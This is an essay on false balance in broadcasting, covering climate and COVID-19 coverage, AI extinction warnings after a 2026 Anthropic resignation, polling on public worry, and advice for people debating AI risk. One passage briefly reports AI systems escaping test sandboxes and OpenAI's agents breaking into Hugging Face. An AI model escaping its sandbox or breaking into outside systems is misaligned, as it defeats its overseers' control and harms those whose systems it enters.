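The most literal remedy for false balance is to seat guests in proportion to expert opinion. The comedian John Oliver did this as a joke on HBO's *Last Week Tonight* in May 2014. He began with one sceptic and the science presenter Bill Nye, then brought on two more sceptics and 96 scientists. The scientists talked at once and drowned out the sceptics.

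Brewer and McKnight randomly assigned 288 people to watch either the four-and-a-half-minute segment or one in which Oliver discussed internet regulation. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how sure they were that people are warming the planet and whether most scientists think so.

| | Other segment | Climate segment | Cohen's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists' views, as viewers saw them | 5.63 | 6.21 | 0.44 |
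| Viewers' own belief | 5.64 | 5.97 | 0.24 |

Oliver's climate segment changed viewers' perception of scientific opinion more than it changed their own belief, as other consensus messages do. The result for their own belief depends on Brewer and McKnight's decision to exclude 15 people who had watched the segment but couldn't say what Oliver thought. With those people included, the difference in belief could have been due to chance.

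People with little interest in the environment learned most about scientists' views. Among the least interested, the predicted rating was 5.87 after the climate segment and 4.48 after the other segment. The most interested gave almost the same rating after either. A comedy show may reach people who would never choose a programme about climate science. But students recruited the participants, whose median age was 21, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

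The experiment also can't show that the number of people on each side caused the effect, because Oliver told viewers before the mock debate that 97% of the scientific papers taking a position endorsed human-caused warming, and explained why one-on-one debates mislead people. In Schmid and colleagues' mock discussions about a vaccine, outnumbering the contrarian did not help. Viewers may need someone to explain that the number of speakers on each side represents the balance of scientific opinion.

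If a panel of 20 guests proportionally represented the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about eight to ten would put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. At most one would put it above 70%, and several would put it at zero. Such a panel would reflect researchers' views more accurately than a debate between someone certain of catastrophe and someone who dismisses it, but viewers would have trouble remembering who thought what.

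### COVID-19 and the talk shows

Climate scientists had decades of research behind them when the BBC wrote its crib sheet, but in early 2020 scientists were still working out how COVID-19 spread. American health officials discouraged the public from buying masks in late February, then recommended cloth face coverings in early April. A presenter who introduced a mask advocate as a contrarian in March would have looked wrong within weeks.

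Much of the conflict in early COVID-19 coverage came from politicians. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (2020), Hart, Chinn and Soroka used software to analyse American newspapers and network television news from March to May 2020. Politicians appeared more often than scientists in newspapers, while network news featured the two about equally. Both were also highly polarised, meaning that the language surrounding Democrats differed from that surrounding Republicans.

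Hart and colleagues suggest that this coverage may have helped divide Americans over the virus. That is plausible and fits what Merkley found on other issues, but politicians were also addressing their supporters directly.

In Germany, the dispute was about scientists who disagreed on air. Television talk shows made several virologists famous. Christian Drosten of the Charité hospital in Berlin generally favoured early, firm action, while Hendrik Streeck of the University of Bonn put more weight on learning to live with the virus. Drosten and others complained of false balance, arguing that the media presented minority positions as if they had as much scientific support as mainstream ones. Other critics complained that journalists had shut out opponents of the restrictions.

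Research on German coverage does not fully support either complaint. In *Die Talkshow-Gesellschaft* (2020), Fröhlich and Hillje found that about two-thirds of guests on the main public talk shows came from politics or the media, so scientists of any opinion were a minority. In *Einseitig, unkritisch, regierungsnah?* (2021), Maurer, Reinemann and Kruschinski found that pandemic coverage in eleven leading news outlets mostly favoured strict measures and often criticised the government for acting too late or not going far enough.

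The second study makes it unlikely that German news in general gave opponents of restrictions equal weight, but it doesn't show what happened on the talk shows, where one well-known dissenter could make a strong impression. It was also hard to say which disagreements were scientific. Drosten and Streeck could both claim authority on how the virus spread, but neither had special authority on how many months of schooling were worth giving up to slow it.

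### Two hosts on the same channel

The best evidence that pandemic broadcasts affected behaviour comes from programmes without a debate. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao, Roth and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) compared two Fox News hosts, Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity. Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020. Hannity played down the danger at first and changed his tone between late February and mid-March.

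Hannity's and Carlson's shows are useful to compare because they were on the same channel, an hour apart, and had similar audiences. Bursztyn and colleagues had people code the transcripts to confirm that the shows' messages differed. They then surveyed more than 1,000 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over about when they had changed their behaviour, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling travel. Hannity's viewers had changed four or five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

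Those answers could reflect the kind of person who prefers each host, so the economists also looked for something that affected which show people watched but was unrelated to their opinions. They chose the time of sunset. People watch more television after dark, and the shows aired at fixed times, so the hour of sunset affected how many people in a county were watching television when Hannity came on. A larger share of them would see him where Fox News was popular. If sunset affects the spread of a virus only through what people watch, the extra cases in those counties must come from the difference between the shows.

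An early version of the paper estimated that a one-standard-deviation tilt towards Hannity, roughly a typical difference between counties, was associated with about 30% more cases on 14 March and just over 20% more deaths two weeks later. The gap in cases began to close after Hannity changed his tone.

These effects are large, and I would treat the exact percentages cautiously. Testing was patchy in March 2020, so recorded cases were a poor measure of infections, and early outbreaks were concentrated in a few places. Sunset times could also have affected the spread of the virus in other ways, such as by changing how long people stayed out in the evening. Still, the transcripts, the survey and the county figures all support the same conclusion.

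The study suggests paying more attention to the host in AI programmes. A viewer who trusts a presenter may adopt the presenter's attitude to a warning whatever the guests say. But Hannity's viewers had to decide immediately whether to stay at home. A person who believes a warning about superintelligence has no similarly immediate decision to make, so researchers can't use hospital records to measure the effects of AI programmes.

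### The Great Barrington Declaration

The Great Barrington Declaration made the rules about false balance hard to apply. Three professors, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, signed it on 4 October 2020 at a libertarian research institute in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They called for "focused protection", in which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and the vulnerable.

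Critics had strong arguments for giving the Great Barrington Declaration little airtime. Other researchers replied in the medical journal The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They doubted that anyone could isolate vulnerable people from a virus circulating freely among everyone else. In a 2021 article for the BMJ, Gavin Yamey and David Gorski compared the declaration to tobacco and oil companies' campaigns to manufacture doubt. The declaration's website also let almost anyone sign, and Sky News found fake names such as "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the signatories.

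Those who wanted the dissent aired could argue that the three professors had credentials most climate contrarians cannot match, and that policymakers had to weigh the harm from closed schools and postponed medical care. Four days after the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the head of the US National Institutes of Health, called the three "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down". The declaration's supporters took the email as proof that officials were manufacturing a consensus by discouraging dissent. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three professors, became head of the institutes in 2025.

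The declaration's claims are easier to judge separately. It predicted that focused protection would be practical, and most public health specialists who commented disagreed. A programme that gave that prediction half its time without mentioning this disagreement was probably creating false balance. The declaration also argued that lockdowns did too much harm to the young and the poor. Whether the harm was too great was partly a question of values, and a public debate about it was legitimate and overdue.

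On 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked. Letting people catch the virus then looked much worse, because they could expect a vaccine within months. Nobody knew in early October that this news would come so soon, so broadcasters had to choose their guests on weaker evidence than their critics have had since.

### Climate, COVID-19 and AI compared

| | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI catastrophe |
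| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of consensus | Very strong on the cause, at about 97% of climate scientists | Weak at first, then strong on some questions | Weak on the odds, with estimates from 0% to 100% |
| Speed of feedback from events | Years to decades | Weeks | Fast for small failures, perhaps too late for the largest |
| Who profits | Fossil fuel companies gain from doubt | Many businesses gain from fewer restrictions, vaccine makers from vaccination | AI companies gain from reassurance and, critics say, from warnings too |
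| Party division | Strong in the United States | Strong in the United States within months | Less clear so far |
| What a contrarian claims | Warming is natural, harmless or not worth preventing | The virus is mild, or restrictions do more harm than good | Either that nobody need worry or that extinction is nearly certain |

The most useful lesson for AI coverage is to judge claims one at a time. The BBC's crib sheet did this for climate change, and the Great Barrington dispute shows the problems that arise when people defend or attack a set of claims as a whole. A programme about AI could state as fact that many researchers are worried, then have guests debate how likely catastrophe is and whether governments should slow development. Presenters could also follow the BBC's rule about telling the audience whom a speaker represents.

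Coverage of quarrels also takes space from other subjects, whichever side a journalist favours. A reporter who quotes a "doomer" only to mock him, or a sceptic only to call her a shill, is still writing about the fight. Such stories would leave little room for the views on AI that most need it, such as a researcher's uncertain estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, just as stories about climate warners and deniers left little room for climate policy.

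The BBC's comparison of climate change denial to denying a football result doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, because no authoritative body has settled the question. The closest equivalent to the IPCC's reviews is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs. It describes experts' disagreement about losing control of AI without resolving it.

People who warn of AI catastrophe should be careful about demanding "due weight", the rule that views get airtime in proportion to their support among experts. The rule reduces the airtime of people who deny climate change, but if producers applied it strictly to estimates of AI risk, the first guests to lose airtime could be those who are nearly sure of extinction, because so few researchers share their view.

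Credentials are also a worse guide on AI than on climate. Climate contrarians had far fewer citations than leading climate scientists, so a viewer who trusted the more accomplished expert would usually have been right. Viewers can't choose that way between Yann LeCun and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton. Financial interests are no easier to use as a guide. The leaked oil industry plan funded efforts to spread doubt about climate change, whereas some of the best-known warnings about AI come from executives who are building it.

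The most important difference between AI and these earlier cases may be how much feedback events provide. Newspapers stopped balancing climate science with sceptics' views after years of reports and temperature records had pointed the same way, and new COVID-19 figures came out every day. Smaller AI accidents could persuade journalists that the warnings are serious, but a sceptic can reasonably reply that a broken safeguard is weak evidence of a risk of extinction. If the warnings are right, conclusive evidence might come too late to use, so editors can't count on events to settle the question the way they did with climate change.

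The lack of a clear party split over AI may not last. In 1988, prominent conservatives, including Bush and Margaret Thatcher, championed the issue of global warming, and American newspapers mostly reported that humans were contributing to it. Within two years the issue had become a political fight, and balanced coverage was normal for more than a decade.

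## The September 2026 broadcasts and public opinion

In September 2026, a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic made human extinction from AI a national news story in the United States, and polls over the next three weeks found most Americans worried about it. These polls measured opinion about AI directly, but they can't show how the broadcasts affected it. Worry about extinction was already growing before the resignation, and the researcher seems to have given most of his interviews without an opponent.

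### The resignation and the interviews

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views within days.

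Other insiders had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. View counts overstate audience size because one person can see the same post several times, but the gap is still enormous.

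The attention was partly planned. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. He had spent only months at Anthropic and acknowledged that he revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. He put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, while the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% with no deadline. People who took Hubinger's "we" to mean AI researchers in general would have overestimated how worried the field is.

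Coxon then gave interviews to Axios, Wired and Time, and appeared on CNN, Fox News and Megyn Kelly's show. In the exchanges that Gizmodo quotes, he never faces a sceptical AI researcher. Wired invited him to explain why his statement had broken through when so many similar ones hadn't. He came closest to a confrontation in Time, where he responded to the journalist Taylor Lorenz's charge of "doomer posting" by calling the word "doomer" "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives say in public.

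Other programmes, such as *Outnumbered* on Fox News, discussed insiders' warnings without the insiders present. Nobody seems to have counted how often Coxon faced an opponent on air. If this was rare, the September 2026 broadcasts were more like Nate Soares's talk at Harvard than the Munk Debate. In that case, the most likely effect is the modest rise in concern that usually follows an unopposed warning.

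### The reply came from elsewhere

Critics mostly answered Coxon outside the broadcasts, so many people probably heard only one side. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were among those who attacked his motives or his argument. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

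Experiments suggest that a charge of self-interest can damage a claim's credibility as much as a flaw in the evidence. Coxon had a good answer to that charge. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he would gain nothing if his warning raised the company's value. Hubinger, whose support gave the warning much of its authority, still worked there, so critics could more easily accuse him of self-interest.

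Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while the left-wing Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Then, on 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

### Concerned, likely or a risk

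In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranged from 27% to 73%. Much of that variation is probably due to how the questions were worded.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll by an American magazine, found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 45% were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

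Ruth, the imaginary viewer, puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, and tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. These answers are consistent. The segment she watched raised her worry but not her estimate, so it might have changed her answer about concern but not her answer about likelihood.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will report how worried they feel, given how unlikely they think extinction is. Others will report how bad extinction would be, and almost anyone who interprets the word that way ought to be very concerned.

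Pollsters also record less concern when they offer a "not sure" option. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a position, 54% of YouGov's respondents and 74% of Quinnipiac's were concerned. Excluding people with no opinion removes about a third of the difference between the two polls. The rest could come from the use of "will" in one question and "could" in the other, from differences in how the pollsters recruit respondents, or from a real change in opinion between April and September.

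Even the word "likely" is hard to interpret. In an older YouGov survey on nine possible causes of extinction, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, far more than in The Argument's poll. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, and 25% said it of an alien invasion. These respondents probably mean that they can imagine it happening.

Saying that AI poses a "risk" takes the least conviction, since people can see a risk in almost anything. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll, possibly the same one, in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified. When YouGov let people choose words for their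 feelings about AI in the spring, 23% chose "scared" and 54% chose "cautious".

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives an earlier result for YouGov's question. CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers AI models that act on their own.

| Poll | When | Who answered | What they said about AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Concerned it will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
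| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concerned it "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Unnamed pollster, in The Express Tribune | Published 16 September 2026 | Americans | A moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Politico, in Landymore | Reported 18 September 2026 | Americans | Could destroy humanity | Most |
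| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worried that models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

The last column's figures for June (27%) and September (73%) are not comparable. In the July 2023 poll in which 70% of voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement, 76% also said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. About three-quarters of Americans may have agreed with wording that loose all along.

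Quinnipiac's 73% also includes people who aren't thinking of AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Coxon's warning was about loss of control, the less common of the two worries.

### What was already changing before September

The best evidence that concern really rose comes from a question YouGov has asked repeatedly. Concern went from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in the spring of 2026. With samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of about five points, but probably not nine. The whole rise came at least five months before Coxon's post.

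Broader measures of opinion moved differently. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement, and was still 52% in June 2026. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

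Young adults in particular became warier of AI, and job losses were among their worries (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, most sharply among the young.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had become a separate public grievance. In three separate trackers cited by Lichtenberg, opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

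Lichtenberg suggests that this hostility gave Coxon a receptive public that Geoffrey Hinton lacked when he left Google in 2023. This is plausible, but Sharma's resignation doesn't fit it well. Sharma warned of danger in the same months that opinion was turning against data centres, and his warning got less than a hundredth as many views as Coxon's.

Coxon attributed his success to timing, pointing to recent cases of AI systems escaping sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and disclosures in August described how. Someone who became frightened in September might have been reacting to those agents, and Coxon might only have prompted them to say so.

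Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his argument.

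The one clear before-and-after comparison suggests that general attitudes to AI hardly changed. Quinnipiac found on 30 September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll of 30 March. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's post, the interviews and Trump's reply all happened between the two polls. Belief in extinction could still have risen without affecting what people expected in their daily lives. But Quinnipiac was already reporting growing pessimism in March, so the September figure can't be attributed to the broadcasts that month.

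The effect of the broadcasts is even harder to separate from that of the post. The post drew more than 100 million views on X within days, when the interviews had barely begun, and people who saw Coxon on television had often read it first. If a survey was already running on 8 September, researchers could compare people who answered on the 7th with similar people who answered on the 9th. To isolate the effect of television, they would also need to know which interviews each respondent had watched.

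It is unknown whether the worry lasted. Quinnipiac published its poll 22 days after Coxon's post, and no national poll from October to early December appears to have asked about extinction again. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, most adults said AI was developing too fast. That fits with lasting concern about extinction, but people could also think so because of jobs or electricity bills. Repeating YouGov's question would be a better test of whether the worry lasted than a poll with new wording.

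### The party gap

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By mid-September 2026, liberals were far more worried than conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap comes almost entirely from rising worry among liberals, since conservatives' views barely changed.

Trump's "hoax" remark is very unlikely to have caused the rise among liberals, because YouGov's figures were online by 15 September, the day after he spoke, and a pollster needs time to interview people and write up the answers. The interviews could have taken place before or after Coxon's post a week earlier, so his warning may have contributed to the rise or may have come too late to affect it.

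Two surveys from earlier in the year give some idea of when the gap opened. For one, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, YouGov asked 2,177 people about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI. The other is the spring survey of 1,099 people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another survey, taken after both Coxon's post and Trump's remark.

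| Interviews | Question | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| 18 February to 1 March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans |
| Published by 15 September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
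| 18 to 21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

The measured gap was 4 points in April and 24 in late September, but the actual increase may have been smaller. The April survey had only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so chance could shift the gap by about ten points either way, and the true April gap might have been zero or 14 points. Liberals and conservatives also tend to differ more than Democrats and Republicans do, since each party has moderates. And people can call AI's risks very serious while thinking of jobs or fraud rather than catastrophe.

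The table suggests that Democrats were probably more worried than Republicans about technology by late winter, before the public had heard of Coxon. Trump's remark may have widened the gap afterwards. The late-September figures are compatible with that, because Republicans had by then had several days to hear him dismiss the danger, but the poll question was about AI's risks in general, so the figures can't show whether his remark had that effect.

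Party leaders didn't divide neatly into Democrats who feared AI and Republicans who liked it, either. Cruz, a Republican, sounded as alarmed as anyone, and a Republican governor had acted against data centres. Among the public, independents were the least concerned group in April, at 38%, partly because 22% of them weren't sure.

Distrust of AI companies is widespread and doesn't seem to stop people worrying about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of Americans held both views. A critic who persuades viewers that AI executives are dishonest therefore won't necessarily make them feel safer.

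### Belief without salience

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

Therefore, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. The other 4% who ranked AI that high, roughly two-thirds of the group, must have had other reasons. Candidates who hear from voters who care passionately about AI will mostly hear about concerns other than extinction.

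The Argument's headline that these voters don't care goes too far. Someone can be seriously worried about AI but still vote on prices and health care, and a list of two issues would then leave AI out. But the result is hard to reconcile with a literal belief that everyone will probably die. Perhaps many of the 27% were expressing a gloomy hunch rather than a forecast they would act on.

Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI affecting their own lives. YouGov's spring survey supports this. 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot, and 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work, hours or pay to AI.

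In the same survey, fewer people were also very concerned about AI ending the human race (18%) than about any of the other 15 harms on YouGov's list, where the figure ranged from 37% for AI reinforcing society's biases to 63% for misleading fake video and audio. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, they chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) more often than AI.

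Opposition to data centres shows that people can make AI a political priority when it affects them directly. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, by one count that Lichtenberg cites. Residents had a specific building to oppose, a council meeting where they could object, and often an estimate of how much their bills would rise. Voters who fear superintelligence have no such local project to oppose, and message tests have found that extinction is a weak theme for getting people to act.

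Politicians can safely ignore public support for an AI policy if nobody bases their vote on it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In answer to another question, 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% favoured slowing it down.

Public priorities can change quickly when a threat becomes real. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. The Hugging Face break-in was evidently not a big enough crisis to change everyday attitudes. But The Argument's figures predate both the break-in and Coxon's post, so voters may now rank AI higher than they did in June.

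A deeper party split could also make AI matter more to voters, since they can act on an issue more easily when the candidates disagree about it. A voter frightened of AI has no reason to choose one party over the other on that issue if Cruz and Sanders are both alarmed. That changes if one party adopts the warnings and the other calls them a hoax, but people may then start taking their beliefs about extinction from their party.

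## What people who warn about AI can do

People who warn of AI catastrophe will usually do better to debate a sceptic than to let the sceptic speak alone, and they can make the debate more informative by asking the host for a few things. This advice is based mostly on experiments about vaccines and climate change. Research on AI itself has focused on what to say, especially which messages make people want to act.

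| Advice | Tested on AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Reply to a sceptic who would otherwise go unanswered | No, but tested on vaccines, climate change and genetically modified food |
| Ask for a precise motion, and for probabilities instead of yes or no | No |
| Ask for a third guest with a middling estimate | No |
| Have the host say where researchers stand | No, but tested on climate change and vaccines |
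| Have the host explain why the programme chose these guests | No, but similar explanations tested on vaccines and climate change |
| Describe a real incident before discussing extinction | Yes, in focus groups |
| Talk about jobs and children to get people to act | Yes, though the evidence on jobs is mixed |
| Ask for specific policies | Yes, in focus groups and polls |

### Whether to accept a debate

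Before Schmid and colleagues staged their mock television discussions about a vaccine, two of them ran six online experiments on whether it helps to answer someone who rejects settled science. They analysed responses from 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Everyone heard or read an interview with a science denier, who attacked a vaccine against an invented disease in five of the experiments and argued against action on climate change in the other. Some people also got a reply from an advocate for the science, and the rest got no reply.

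The advocate gave the facts, explained what was wrong with the denier's argument, or did both. For example, if the denier demanded that vaccines be 100% safe, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record, or explain that the demand was impossible to meet because no medical product is completely safe.

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered him. A reply reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.49 and to their intentions by 0.57, which are medium-sized effects in units much like Cohen's *d*. The two methods worked about equally well, and using both had no reliable added benefit. Replies didn't backfire among American conservatives or people who already doubted vaccines, and if anything, these groups benefited most.

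But in most of the experiments, people ended up less favourable to the science than they had started, even after a reply. The researchers therefore advise advocates to take part unless refusing would get the debate cancelled. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* reports that the World Health Organization's European office also tells people who face vaccine opponents on talk shows to avoid giving the opponents centre stage.

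That exception applies better to vaccines than to AI. Most of the audience already accepts vaccines, so a cancelled programme is a good result for a vaccine advocate. Someone who warns about AI is usually trying to change people's minds, which a cancelled programme can't do.

Whether a speaker who warns about AI should agree to debate a sceptic depends on what the producer would do after a refusal. In an invented example, viewers would put the risk of extinction at 12% if the producer dropped the item, 10% if the sceptic appeared alone and 11% after a debate. A speaker who wants viewers to take the risk seriously should then accept if the producer is more likely than not to go ahead with the sceptic alone. If the debate would leave viewers at 14%, accepting is better whatever the producer would do. The speaker can ask the producer whether the programme will go ahead anyway.

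A speaker can also suggest a different format, such as a moderated talk. In Kestin and Soares' survey, newcomers to the subject were more worried after the moderated talk at Harvard.

Advocates can prepare for most objections with a few answers. Attacks on vaccines mostly fall into five topics and use five rhetorical techniques, so an advocate who rebuts either the topics or the techniques needs only five answers. Objections to AI warnings are about as repetitive. The sceptic will probably say that the idea is science fiction, that engineers will keep control, that dangerous AI is decades away, that the warnings distract from present harms, or that companies use the warnings to advertise their products.

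### When the opponent is not a denier

*How do you argue with a science denial meme?* defines science denial as contesting claims that have broad scientific consensus and substantial evidence behind them. Yann LeCun's prediction that people will keep AI under control doesn't fit this definition, because researchers have no consensus on how likely people are to fail. A speaker who accused him of using a denier's tricks would be wrong about the state of the field and would probably look desperate.

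Part of the result may still apply, because it doesn't depend on which speaker is right. The disease and the vaccine were invented, so people knew little about them beyond what the experimenters and the two speakers said. If a reply weakens the previous speaker's influence under those conditions, it should help sceptics as much as warners. The small AI Impacts study, in which counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates of the risk, is consistent with this. The experiments therefore give warners a good reason to answer sceptics, though they don't suggest that warners will win the debate.

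It is also fair to point out a flaw in an argument when experts disagree, provided that the speaker applies the same standard to both sides. Sceptics who want proof that AI will kill everyone and warners who want proof that it never will are both asking for something nobody could supply in advance.

### What to ask of the host

The motion is the first thing to negotiate. A clearer motion than the Munk Debate's would be "Without new regulation, there is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100." The wording is clumsy, but researchers might split fairly evenly on it.

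If there is no motion, the host can start by asking each guest for a probability and a date. Guests who say 20% and 2% still disagree widely, but neither can portray the other as certain. The host can then ask what evidence would change each estimate. Some guests will have good reasons for refusing to give a number, and the host should let them explain instead of treating the refusal as an estimate of zero.

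A third guest whose estimate of the risk is near the middle would be more useful than another ally. The first of Schmid and colleagues' three experiments found weak evidence that five advocates worked better than three against a denier, but only when one of them replied to him. The two larger experiments did not show this effect. If the programme has no room for a third guest, the host could read out a short statement from a researcher whose estimate is near the middle.

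Nobody seems to have tested any of these requests on a debate about AI, although a test wouldn't cost much. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from a British organisation that studies social movements, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments on AI messages.

Journalists can make these changes without waiting for a guest to ask. They can also interview only the person giving the warning and raise the objections themselves, or interview both guests one after the other so that each has time to finish an argument. If they keep the debate, they can choose a narrower question that divides researchers, such as whether AI that improves itself would lead to runaway progress. A single interview with hard questions is probably best if the interviewer knows the subject. The BBC's trouble with Nigel Lawson suggests that many interviewers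 won't know it, and a narrow debate is safer for them because the guests can correct each other.

### One statement about expert opinion

A host could introduce a debate about extinction with this weight-of-evidence statement, which takes about 20 seconds to read aloud:

> Nobody can measure the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster, and AI researchers disagree about it. In a 2023 survey, their middle estimate was one in twenty. More than a third said at least one in ten, and some said zero.

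People who fear AI could object that the survey is old, so the statement includes its year. Newer surveys can't simply replace it because they used different questions or covered much smaller groups.

They could also object that "one in twenty" will reassure people, and the AI Impacts study suggested that it may well do so. But someone who had assumed that most researchers expect a disaster is better informed after learning that they don't. A warner might want the host to add that safety specialists give higher figures. To be fair, the host would then have to mention the superforecasters' much lower ones, which would make the statement too long for most programmes.

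Sceptics could object that most researchers invited to take the survey didn't reply, and that those who did were guessing. The opening words already describe the answers as guesses. The low response rate is harder to address in 20 seconds, though the host could put it on screen. Some sceptics would prefer no number at all, because any number sounds like a measurement. That would probably be worse, because viewers would then hear figures only from the two guests.

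In climate experiments, telling people that nearly all scientists agree raised perceived consensus by more than a contrarian lowered it. But people who warn about AI have to report that experts disagree. This may leave viewers unsure what to think, which would be an accurate understanding of the state of expert opinion.

### How to prepare an audience

In psychology, inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument and explaining its flaw before they encounter it. Cook and colleagues did this in their first experiment by explaining the tobacco industry's staged debates to some people before they read an article. The explanation protected perceived consensus and also lowered trust in contrarian scientists, which averaged 3.20 out of 5 among people who read the explanation first and 3.38 among those who read only the article.

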